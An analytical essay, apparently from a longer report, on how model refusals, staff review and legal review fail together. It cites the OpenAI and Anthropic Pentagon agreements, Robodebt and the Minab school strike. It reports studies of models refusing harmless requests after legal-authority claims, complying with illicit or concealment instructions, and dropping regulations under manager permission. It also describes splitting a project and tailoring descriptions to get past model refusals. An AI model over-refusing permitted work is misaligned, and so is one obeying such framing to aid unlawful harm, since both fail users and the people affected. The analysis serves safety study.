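### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 to supply models for classified work, and amended the agreement on 2 March. The company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI says several protections uphold these red lines, but the protections vary widely in how much they depend on legal interpretation.

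| Protection | What it can stop | Does it depend on a reading of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stack (the model's training and OpenAI's filters) | Requests that the model declines or a filter blocks | Only if OpenAI defines forbidden requests by their legality |
| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model on board a drone or other device | No |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Uses that they see and can get stopped | Partly, if they judge uses by the contract |
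| Contract: weapons clause | Uses for which law or policy already requires human control | Yes |
| Contract: surveillance amendment | Deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data | Partly |
| Existing law | Unlawful uses | Yes |

The cleared staff work for OpenAI, so they supplement operator review by the Pentagon's own personnel rather than replace it.

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, subject to its operational requirements and established safety protocols. The weapons clause bars using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids only uses that some other rule already restricts.

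The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander wants a model to choose targets for a group of drones within a fixed area for one hour. Pentagon lawyers could conclude that the commander exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. The policy would then require no further human control, and the contract clause would also allow the use. If the lawyers read the directive more strictly, the policy and the clause would both forbid it. The clause and the legal review lead to the same result either way because the clause applies the policy's standard.

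The word "independently" leaves a second loophole. If an officer approves a list of targets the model drew up, the model arguably isn't directing the weapons independently, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each name.

The clause gives OpenAI a contractual right to object, and the company could end the agreement if it thought the Pentagon had broken the terms. OpenAI therefore has a reason to interpret the law for itself, as a second party. But it first has to learn how the model is being used, and then be willing to dispute its customer's lawyers' reading of the law.

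The surveillance terms changed more. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of legal authorities. Under the amendment, the Pentagon understands the limit to cover deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. This restriction would still apply if a lawyer decided that agencies may freely buy location records, so the contract forbids something that the law may allow. But the amendment still opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", and it covers only intentional surveillance, so the parties could disagree about a search for foreigners that also collects Americans' data.

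The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This restriction depends on whether the customer is one of those agencies, which is a fact that a legal opinion can't change.

OpenAI has two replies to the charge that all this rests on the Pentagon's view of the law. The first is that the company controls the safety stack. It says it has full discretion over its safeguards, won't supply models without them, and can run and update filters to check that nobody crosses the red lines. This is the better reply because OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons has no exception for lawful uses, so a filter that enforced it would block the drone request even after the lawyers had cleared it. The Pentagon could then complain that the filter was blocking a lawful purpose the contract allows, and the published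 terms don't settle what would happen next. Whether this layer is independent therefore depends on OpenAI keeping its stricter rule when a customer objects.

Cloud-only deployment supports the same reply for weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement rules out. That removes the most obvious way to use the model in such a weapon, particularly where an enemy can jam radio signals. However, a drone with a reliable data link could still take instructions from a model in a data centre, so the restriction makes autonomous use harder but not impossible.

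The second reply is that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes in law or policy would not loosen it. This would matter a great deal for Directive 3000.09, because the Pentagon wrote that directive and can rewrite it. In the contract language OpenAI has published, however, only the directive carries a date, in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without dates. Other parts of the contract may tie those to their current versions too. Even then, a new legal opinion can give "appropriate levels of human judgment" a looser meaning without any change to the directive's text.

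### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to say no

Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on one reading of the law. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its usage policy for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from second-guessing military expertise.

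The two restrictions named the forbidden uses outright, so a permissive legal opinion could not have loosened them. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the policy as a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government version of Claude had safety training and a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the scores either, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

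OpenAI's agreement has roughly the opposite strengths. The company can run its own filters and may see a forbidden use, but parts of its contract forbid little that the law allows. A customer that wanted a safeguard that didn't depend on its lawyers' reading of the law would need a contract that forbids some lawful uses, as Anthropic's does, and a vendor that can run its own filters, as OpenAI can.

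The Pentagon objects that no supplier should have this power. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that its terms would restrict the military more than the law does and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. AFPI, a policy institute that backed the government in court, argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, unlike a private company, answer to the public for the conduct of war.

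This is a serious argument about who should decide, but accepting it makes the remaining safeguards less independent. If every supplier has to allow any lawful use, switching developers won't change the standard. The military can therefore gain more control over its decisions while losing a layer of safeguards.

Refusal also carries a safety risk, because a model that declines an urgent request in combat could get people killed. The judges who later sided with the Pentagon gave this risk weight. Undisputed evidence before the California court showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so the company could not switch Claude off during an operation. But Claude's training might still lead it to refuse at a bad moment.

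Talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to designate a supplier that refused to allow these uses, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

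That second designation was still in force in late 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon began moving to other suppliers without waiting for the outcome, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete.

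### Whether refusals follow official authority

Training might also link refusals to the law by giving models a general habit of siding with whoever makes the rules. Refusals would then tend to fail where legal review fails, even if no contract or written rule connected them.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) offers some evidence. The researchers used a model to write 1,290 requests from people who wanted help breaking a rule, such as a journalist trying to get around an authoritarian government's censors. In most cases the rule was unjust or pointless, came from a body with no right to impose it, was unfairly applied, or allowed a justified exception. The rest were control cases, in which the rule was fair and the model ought to refuse. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, and another model classified the answers. Two human reviewers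 checked a sample of 200 and mostly agreed with its classification.

The models gave usable help in 24.6% of 19,430 responses about rules that did not deserve obedience, compared with 4.2% in the control cases. The other responses include flat refusals and sympathetic answers that suggested alternatives but left the person unable to do what they had asked. The models withheld help in 59.6% of cases where the information requested was not dangerous in itself. Many other requests called for information that could be dangerous, which might explain the caution in those cases. In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience before declining to help.

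This fits the idea that refusals track rules more closely than harm. If a model treats the existence of a rule as a reason to refuse, it may treat official permission as a reason to help. The model would then accept a surveillance request for much the same reason that the lawyers had approved it.

The experiment doesn't establish that second step. Its users were trying to evade authority, whereas the worrying case for operator and legal review is an official with authority who asks for something harmful. A model could refuse both the journalist and the official because both requests look risky. The rules came from landlords, clubs and employers as well as governments, so the results may reflect a general tendency to refuse help with breaking rules. The models also responded somewhat to legitimacy, helping most often (in 32.9% of cases) when the body behind the rule had no right to impose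 it.

Models differ enough to matter to anyone choosing one as a layer. Help with bad rules ranged from 7.7% for a small version of GPT-5.4 to 58.0% for Grok-4. Grok-4 also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, so it was more permissive in general and not much better at telling good rules from bad. A more direct test would give models the same harmful request several times, changing only whether the act was lawful and whether an official had approved it. If approval alone made models comply, their refusals would depend on authority, as legal review does.

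### One leadership over several layers

Even if the model, the staff and the lawyers use different standards, the same leaders may control the conditions under which all three work. Leaders can set a deadline that leaves staff little time to check, appoint lawyers who are likely to approve their plans, and negotiate with the developer for a model that refuses fewer requests. A leader who badly wants a particular result then becomes a common cause of failure in all three, and the chain of command is the coupling factor.

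Procurement can give military commanders influence over a filter in a developer's data centre. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports on records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit that show the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase did not appear in the final signed version of the contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). The records therefore show that the military wanted such a tool, but not whether it got one.

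It is often reasonable for a customer to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the same negotiation can also remove correct refusals, and the developer may have trouble telling them from mistaken ones when it can't see the customer's work.

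The choice of senior military lawyers and the limits on AI suppliers are not separate protections against a bad decision by the defence secretary, because he can control both. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. A year later he set the "any lawful use" policy for AI contracts and gave Anthropic three days to accept it. These actions don't prove that the Pentagon has used AI unlawfully.

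The review of Anthropic had a similar weakness. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the department excludes a supplier under the law that Lin considered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had been negotiating with the company. An official who has been negotiating with a company has an obvious stake in how its risk is assessed.

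Suppliers also share incentives. Anthropic says that its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Any developer deciding whether to keep a strict filter can see that loss, so several companies may relax their safeguards for the same reason without discussing it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments, shows what can happen when the leaders who want a system also control its checks. It used no AI model that could refuse a request, so protection had to come from staff and lawyers.

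The scheme compared what people had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claim benefits while out of work. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and so produce a debt they did not owe. The law required officials to work out benefits from what people actually earned in each fortnight.

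Staff had previously checked such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The new scheme cut much of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, so the decision to automate weakened operator review before any case reached it.

The lawyers did notice the problem, according to the *Report* (2023) of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In December 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. But the version that went to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was necessary, and Cabinet did not learn of the lawyers' warning.

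The Commission found that the head of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent, knowing that the minister wanted to pursue it. It also found that Morrison failed to ask why the legal position had changed and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

After a public outcry in January 2017, the Social Services lawyers wrote a second piece of advice that accepted averaging as a last resort. This reading was more convenient for the department, although the legislation on fortnightly income had not changed. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that the practice was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised.

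The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017. The departments assured the Ombudsman's office that the scheme was lawful, and the Commission concluded that the departments had misled the office. The Ombudsman's report that April recommended fairer procedures and clearer letters but did not challenge the scheme's legal basis. The scheme continued for more than two years after the report, and by the end the government had claimed about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people.

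### Why legal review may still be the most separate layer

Robodebt also provides evidence for the lawyers' independence. In 2014, the department's in-house lawyers gave unwelcome advice that turned out to be right, even though the minister wanted the savings. Legal review still failed as a layer of protection, because officials could go ahead without acting on the advice or showing it to Cabinet. Better legal training would not have prevented this, but a rule requiring the advice to accompany the proposal might have.

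Lawyers have reasons to resist pressure that don't apply to a model or an analyst. They owe professional duties to the courts as well as to their clients, and a regulator can discipline them or bar them from practice for serious misconduct. Those duties come from outside the organisation, so its leaders can't negotiate them away as they might negotiate a filter's settings. But a lawyer can give a permissive answer to an uncertain legal question without breaching any duty, and many legal questions about AI are uncertain.

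Courts are even further removed. Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. In 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion, and the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court that November. In the United States, Lin ruled against a president and a defence secretary on what they had described as a national security matter, which no analyst or model inside the Pentagon could have done.

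But a court acts only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm has happened. Carney's ruling helped only one person, because the tribunal did not publish such decisions and the department avoided a public test by not appealing. People an agency tracks through a classified system may never know they have grounds to sue. Judges may also defer to the officials whose decision they are reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals court in Washington was reluctant to override the Pentagon's judgement during an active military conflict, and in April it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation.

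Outside regulators can start investigations without a plaintiff, but they often depend on the organisation they are investigating for facts. To address this for the Ombudsman, the Royal Commission proposed a legal duty for department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the office's investigations.

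## When every layer sees the same description of the task

The person who wants a task done is usually the one who tells the model, the staff and the lawyers what it is for. If that description is false or incomplete, all three can miss the same problem, even when they apply different standards and nobody pressures them.

### One request through three reviews

Suppose the operations director of a large company wants an AI model to rank 400 employees by how many days they are likely to miss next year. The request form gives the purpose as planning cover for busy periods, but the director intends to use the ranking to decide whom to dismiss. Because the ranking relies on past absences, employees who have been ill, disabled or pregnant will tend to come near the top, and dismissing them on that basis would probably be unlawful.

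The model receives the form and the attendance records, and it produces the ranking because planning cover is ordinary work. An analyst in human resources (HR) reads the ranking alongside the form, confirms that the figures match the records and approves the ranking. That check can catch a miscounted absence, but it can't reveal what the director will do with the list.

The company's lawyer reads the same form and advises that an employer may use attendance records to plan staffing. Legal advice normally rests on the facts the client supplies, and a careful lawyer says so in the opinion. But if the director forwards only the conclusion, colleagues learn that the lawyer approved the ranking but not that the approval covers only its use in planning staffing.

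The root cause of the layers' joint miss is the false purpose, and the coupling factor is the form they all relied on. Even a more expert employment lawyer would have given the same advice on the same facts. Robodebt had a similar weakness, because Australia's Cabinet and later its Ombudsman relied on the departments' own account of whether the scheme was lawful.

A partial description is harder to catch than a false one. The director may really intend to use the ranking to plan cover, but leave the dismissals off the form. Every statement on the form is then true, so a reviewer who checks each one will find nothing wrong.

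### Splitting a project into parts

The director could also divide the work among teams. One team asks the model to tidy the attendance records, another to forecast absences, and a third to draft dismissal letters for a list of names. If the model handles these requests in separate sessions, no session contains the whole project. Each analyst checks one output, and the lawyer may see only the letters.

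An audit of the individual requests might find no misses, because tidying records, forecasting absences and drafting letters are all lawful. Only the combination does harm, and no layer reviewed it, so an audit that counted projects instead of requests would find a miss rate of 100%.

Organisations often split work for good reasons. Specialists handle different stages, and intelligence agencies limit each person's access to secrets to prevent leaks. But those limits can also stop a lawyer from learning how the parts of a secret programme fit together.

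### How one memo affects models and people

A description can also make an unlawful task look like routine procedure. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested this by asking 18 AI models and a group of HR professionals to choose 25 job interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the listed questions, such as "Are you pregnant?", were unlawful under US federal employment law. Some participants received a memo stating that company policy required interviewers to assess candidates' health, family obligations and religious observance.

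The HR professionals chose unlawful questions 1.2% of the time without the memo and 11.6% of the time with it, or about three questions per interview. The models varied far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0% to 63.4%. With the memo, half of the models did worse than the people, but Claude Opus 4.7 almost never chose an unlawful question.

These averages show how a shared description can make failures dependent. If one interview in ten came with the memo, the HR professionals' overall rate of choosing an unlawful question would be about 2.2%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors only when the memo was present, and the professionals' rate in those interviews is 11.6%. They would therefore be about five times as likely as average to choose an unlawful question in the interviews where the model also errs.

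The study did not measure joint misses directly. The HR professionals chose their own questions instead of reviewing a model's list, and different people worked with and without the memo. The main human figures come from only 41 people without the memo and 36 with it, after Nghiem and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks. When everyone is included, the rate rises from 5.1% to 12.0%, a much smaller relative increase than in the main figures.

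Framing can affect lawyers and judges too. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports experiments in which judges responded differently to a contract mistake depending on whether it hurt the buyer or the seller, although the cost was the same. The paper also cites other research finding that lawyers are at least as vulnerable as judges. These experiments concern gains and losses, so they don't show how often a lawyer would accept a misleading account of an AI project. The HR results are closer to that situation.

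### When the description is frank

A full and honest description helps only if the layers act on it, and models often don't. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, built 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts. They combined situations from Chinese and US court judgments, covering 269 types of offence, with 50 kinds of illicit intent, such as seeking practical help or an excuse to use afterwards. Another model judged whether each answer gave assistance, and people checked how reliable its ratings were.

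GPT-4o avoided helping in only about 57% of cases in each country. Most of the ten models had rates below 75%, and rates ranged from 14.5% for Magistral on the Chinese cases to 84.9% for a small Llama model on the American ones. The models were more likely to help with non-violent offences than with violent ones. They were also more likely to help people who wanted a deceptive justification for an offence they had committed than people who wanted help committing one.

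Those models are now old, but newer ones are similarly uneven. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, found that models declined about 95% of requests involving violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Some of that advice may have been fine to give. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gives a clearer example of ordinary work going wrong. Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.1 broke copyright law in about 42% of trials, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so in about 38% on some tasks.

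Models can respond very differently to the same instruction. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive instructs an AI agent to help conceal fraud and violence. GPT-5.2 refused in all ten runs, while Gemini 3 Pro complied in nine and GLM 4.7 in all ten.

Even when models often comply with openly criminal requests, the layers can still fail independently. A lawyer who reads that a client wants to destroy evidence will probably recognise the crime, whichever model the client uses. Legal review may therefore help most with offences that look like office work, which models are worst at catching. That advantage disappears if the task description leaves out the facts that would have alerted the lawyer.

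### Quoting the lawyers to the model

Legal approval can also become part of the description. Suppose the model objects to the absence ranking, and the director adds a note that the company's lawyer has cleared it. If the model treats the note as a reason to comply, a mistake by the lawyer will lead the model to make the same mistake.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) found that claims of legal authority can also make models refuse more. The researchers tested four small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, using 1,000 alarming-sounding but harmless requests about violence, sex, harm, illegality and unethical conduct. They sent each request with no introduction, and again with an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. The models could not verify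 either claim.

The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused, first without an introduction and then with the supreme-court claim.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

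The claim increased refusals by a factor of about 1.8 to 18 for Llama, Gemma and Apertus, but hardly changed them for Qwen. The defence-lawyer claim, which the researchers tested only in English, also raised refusals, to 14.3% for Apertus. For Gemma and Apertus, each legal claim produced more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions did. Rewording the claims on one set of requests changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

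Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the effect is much weaker in German than in French. Their figures clearly support this for Apertus, but Llama's increase was larger in German. The pattern changed again when the models were asked to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss court judgments. With the supreme-court claim, Llama's refusals rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing in any language. An organisation therefore can't assume that a result in one language or on one task will hold for another.

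*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from larger models, although those models date from 2024. It analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from those requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the wording itself seems to matter. They suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

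If quoting a lawyer's approval also made models more suspicious of harmful requests, it would make a joint miss less likely. Neither study shows this, because every request was legitimate. A model might become more suspicious of harmless requests near the boundary and still accept authority as a reason to help with a harmful one. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper that they had not tested genuinely harmful requests. They also used models far smaller than frontier models, which developers train differently and may surround with filters.

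Authority has had the opposite effect in other tests. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants that were told about an environmental regulation. Suppliers that met its standard cost nearly twice as much as those that didn't. The researchers tested each model with four levels of penalty, from none to a large fine. When the prompt included a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty. A board policy of cutting costs reduced compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models.

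Models sometimes resisted more when an employee simply claimed the right to decide. With a weak penalty, GPT-OSS still followed the regulation 67% of the time after such a claim, although Qwen 3.5 did so only 12% of the time. When an employee cited an urgent deadline, no model followed the regulation more than 9% of the time.

These tests used mild wording that told the models about the regulation without ordering them to follow it, which probably made the permission more persuasive. They also concerned managers and boards, not lawyers. Still, they suggest that where an approval appears matters. A model may treat an approval in the organisation's own instructions as company policy, but suspect a trick when a user claims without evidence to be a lawyer. None of these experiments gave a frontier model a harmful request with and without a lawyer's specific approval, so they leave open whether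 such approval changes the model's response.

Even if a model becomes more suspicious of legal claims, the protection may not last. Staff whose legitimate work it keeps refusing will ask the developer to fix the problem. If the developer responds by training the model to trust statements of legal approval, the model's refusals will no longer be independent of legal review.

### Requesters who want approval

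A manager who needs approval for a project will tend to emphasise the features that reviewers like and leave out those that might cause trouble, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. Because every layer must approve the project, a description that reassures the lawyers but leads the model to refuse is of little use. The manager therefore has a reason to look for a description that every layer will approve, and this favours descriptions that hit weaknesses the layers share.

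An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that three layers each independently miss 5% of harmful projects when the description is plain. All three then miss about one in 8,000. Now suppose that one requester in ten finds a description that each layer misses 55% of the time, even though the layers still judge it separately. Each layer's overall miss rate rises to 10%, so the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.1%. The actual rate is:

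0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.0168, or about 1.7%.

That is roughly seventeen times the prediction, and more than 99% of the joint misses come from requesters who chose their description to win approval. If every requester did the same, the joint miss rate would reach 16.6%. The product rule would then be accurate again, but only if it used each layer's new miss rate of 55%. An organisation that had tested its layers on plainly described projects would still be using a miss rate of 5%.

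### Giving reviewers another view of the task

Some framing effects are easy to reduce. Nghiem and colleagues added an instruction that named the relevant employment laws and told participants not to ask about protected characteristics. With this instruction, the HR professionals' rate of unlawful choices under the company memo fell from 11.6% to 1.9%, and most models improved too. Okamoto and colleagues found that when neutrally asked to double-check, models often corrected choices that broke the regulation, and most models usually kept choices that complied.

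These remedies worked because the information needed for the right answer was already available. An interviewer can see that "Are you pregnant?" is a question about pregnancy. The lawyer in the absence example can't see that dismissals are planned, and a reminder about discrimination law would not reveal them. Someone has to tell the lawyer what the director left out.

The simplest remedy is to let a reviewer question the requester. The lawyer could ask who will receive the ranking, what decisions will follow from it and why it covers departments that have no busy periods. An honest director who had left something out would probably supply it, while a dishonest one who lied would have to put a specific false statement on record, which is riskier than leaving a box on a form blank. Questions work less well when the requester is senior to the reviewer or when the reviewer has only a few minutes.

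A separately written statement of facts doesn't depend on the requester's candour. In the example, the database administrator knows which records the project uses, and the HR manager planning the reorganisation knows what the ranking is for. If one of them described the project to the lawyer without first reading the director's form, any conflict between the two accounts would give the lawyer a reason to investigate. The second account adds little if its writer asks the director what to write. Even an account written without the director's help can repeat an error if both writers rely on the same faulty database.

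The statement can be worthwhile even if it exposes only some false descriptions. If misleading descriptions were the shared cause in the earlier common-shock example, a statement that let the lawyers catch half of them would nearly halve the joint miss rate. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same form would barely change it.

Neither remedy is enough for a split project if the reviewer asks about only one part. Somebody needs the authority to see all the connected requests, who will receive the results and what the final decision will be. For the absence ranking, that reviewer would see the forecast and the dismissal letters together. The lawyer's approval should also list the uses it covers and lapse if the project changes, so that nobody can treat permission to plan cover for absences as permission to dismiss people.

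Reviewing whole projects takes time, and in classified work it means giving at least one person wider access than secrecy rules would normally allow. An organisation could reserve these reviews for projects that affect people's jobs, liberty or lives. Someone other than the requester should decide which projects qualify, because the requester's decision would rest on the same description that the reviewer is supposed to check.

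## When every layer relies on the same data

Reviewers can miss the same error even when nobody has misled them. A military database lists a building as a barracks, although the soldiers left years ago and a clinic moved in. A commander asks an AI model to plan a strike on the barracks, and the model has no reason to refuse. An analyst confirms that the coordinates match the database. A lawyer correctly advises that an army may attack enemy barracks. The strike hits a clinic because all three reasoned well from the same outdated record.

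The outdated entry is the root cause and the shared database is the coupling factor, so adding reviewers who consult it barely helps. If 2% of the buildings it lists as military are now civilian, and every reviewer approves whatever it lists, 2% of the approved targets will be civilian, however many reviewers there are. If one reviewer instead checks recent photographs and spots 90% of the civilian buildings without rejecting any military ones, the share falls to about 0.2%.

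Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He warns that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

### Wrong records, missing facts and summaries

In the clinic example, the layers share a source, so they all read the same wrong entry. A record that someone else compiled from other evidence could contradict that entry.

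A shared omission is harder to notice. A welfare agency might check a person's tax, address and benefit records before stopping a payment, but none of the three mentions that the person is in hospital. Every entry is accurate and the records agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the omission, and someone has to look for the missing fact.

Layers can also depend on a model's summary. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, takes in material from language models such as Claude, which scan and summarise documents. If a model summarises a 60-page file and overlooks the one line noting that a building now looks like a school, it won't refuse to plan the strike, and the analyst and the lawyer won't see that line in its summary. All three layers then fail because of one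 omission, even though the organisation had the right information.

Linking each sentence of a summary to its source helps reviewers catch invented claims but not omissions, because omitted information has no link to follow. To find those, reviewers would need to read part of the file themselves, such as the newest entries, or run a second search only for signs of civilian use.

### The strike on the Minab school

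On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once been part of the base. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

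Sources differ on how many people died and how many missiles hit the compound. A UN fact-finding mission reported two cruise missiles and 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, while O'Connor's article of 26 November gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting the compound.

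The Pentagon had not released its findings by the date of O'Connor's article. An officer from outside CENTCOM reportedly submitted a report in April, and in May CENTCOM's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Most of what is public about the checks before the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials, former officers and satellite photographs.

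### The checks before the strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the armed forces, still listed the school as part of the base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, three public entrances opened, and somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Washington Post (2026) found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. CENTCOM officers reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from the DIA's listing without checking it against current images, so this step had no separate source of facts.

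The listing sat in a 1980s database that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible, so their age alone doesn't explain the mistake. Somebody either didn't look at them closely or didn't recognise a school.

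One analyst did notice the changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The analyst had a separate source of facts and came to the right conclusion, but it never reached the people planning the strike, so they were all missing the same information.

In CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Such a warning contains no facts about the building, but it gives commanders a reason to doubt the record even if the record is wrong. This is the only check reported to have alerted the people deciding, and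 they allegedly overrode it. The Pentagon has not confirmed that account.

Legal review is the least documented step. According to Albergotti, the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Just Security says US doctrine places a judge advocate at each level of command to confirm that targets are lawful. It argues that a legal review based on the DIA's stale listing would not have exposed the error. That is an inference from how the process normally works. No published account establishes which documents the lawyers saw or whether they reviewed this target individually.

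A lawyer can notice that targeting data is out of date without having separate intelligence. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian, so the lawyer can ask when someone last looked at the building. If the answer were seven years ago, the lawyer would have a reason to withhold approval, even without knowing about the school.

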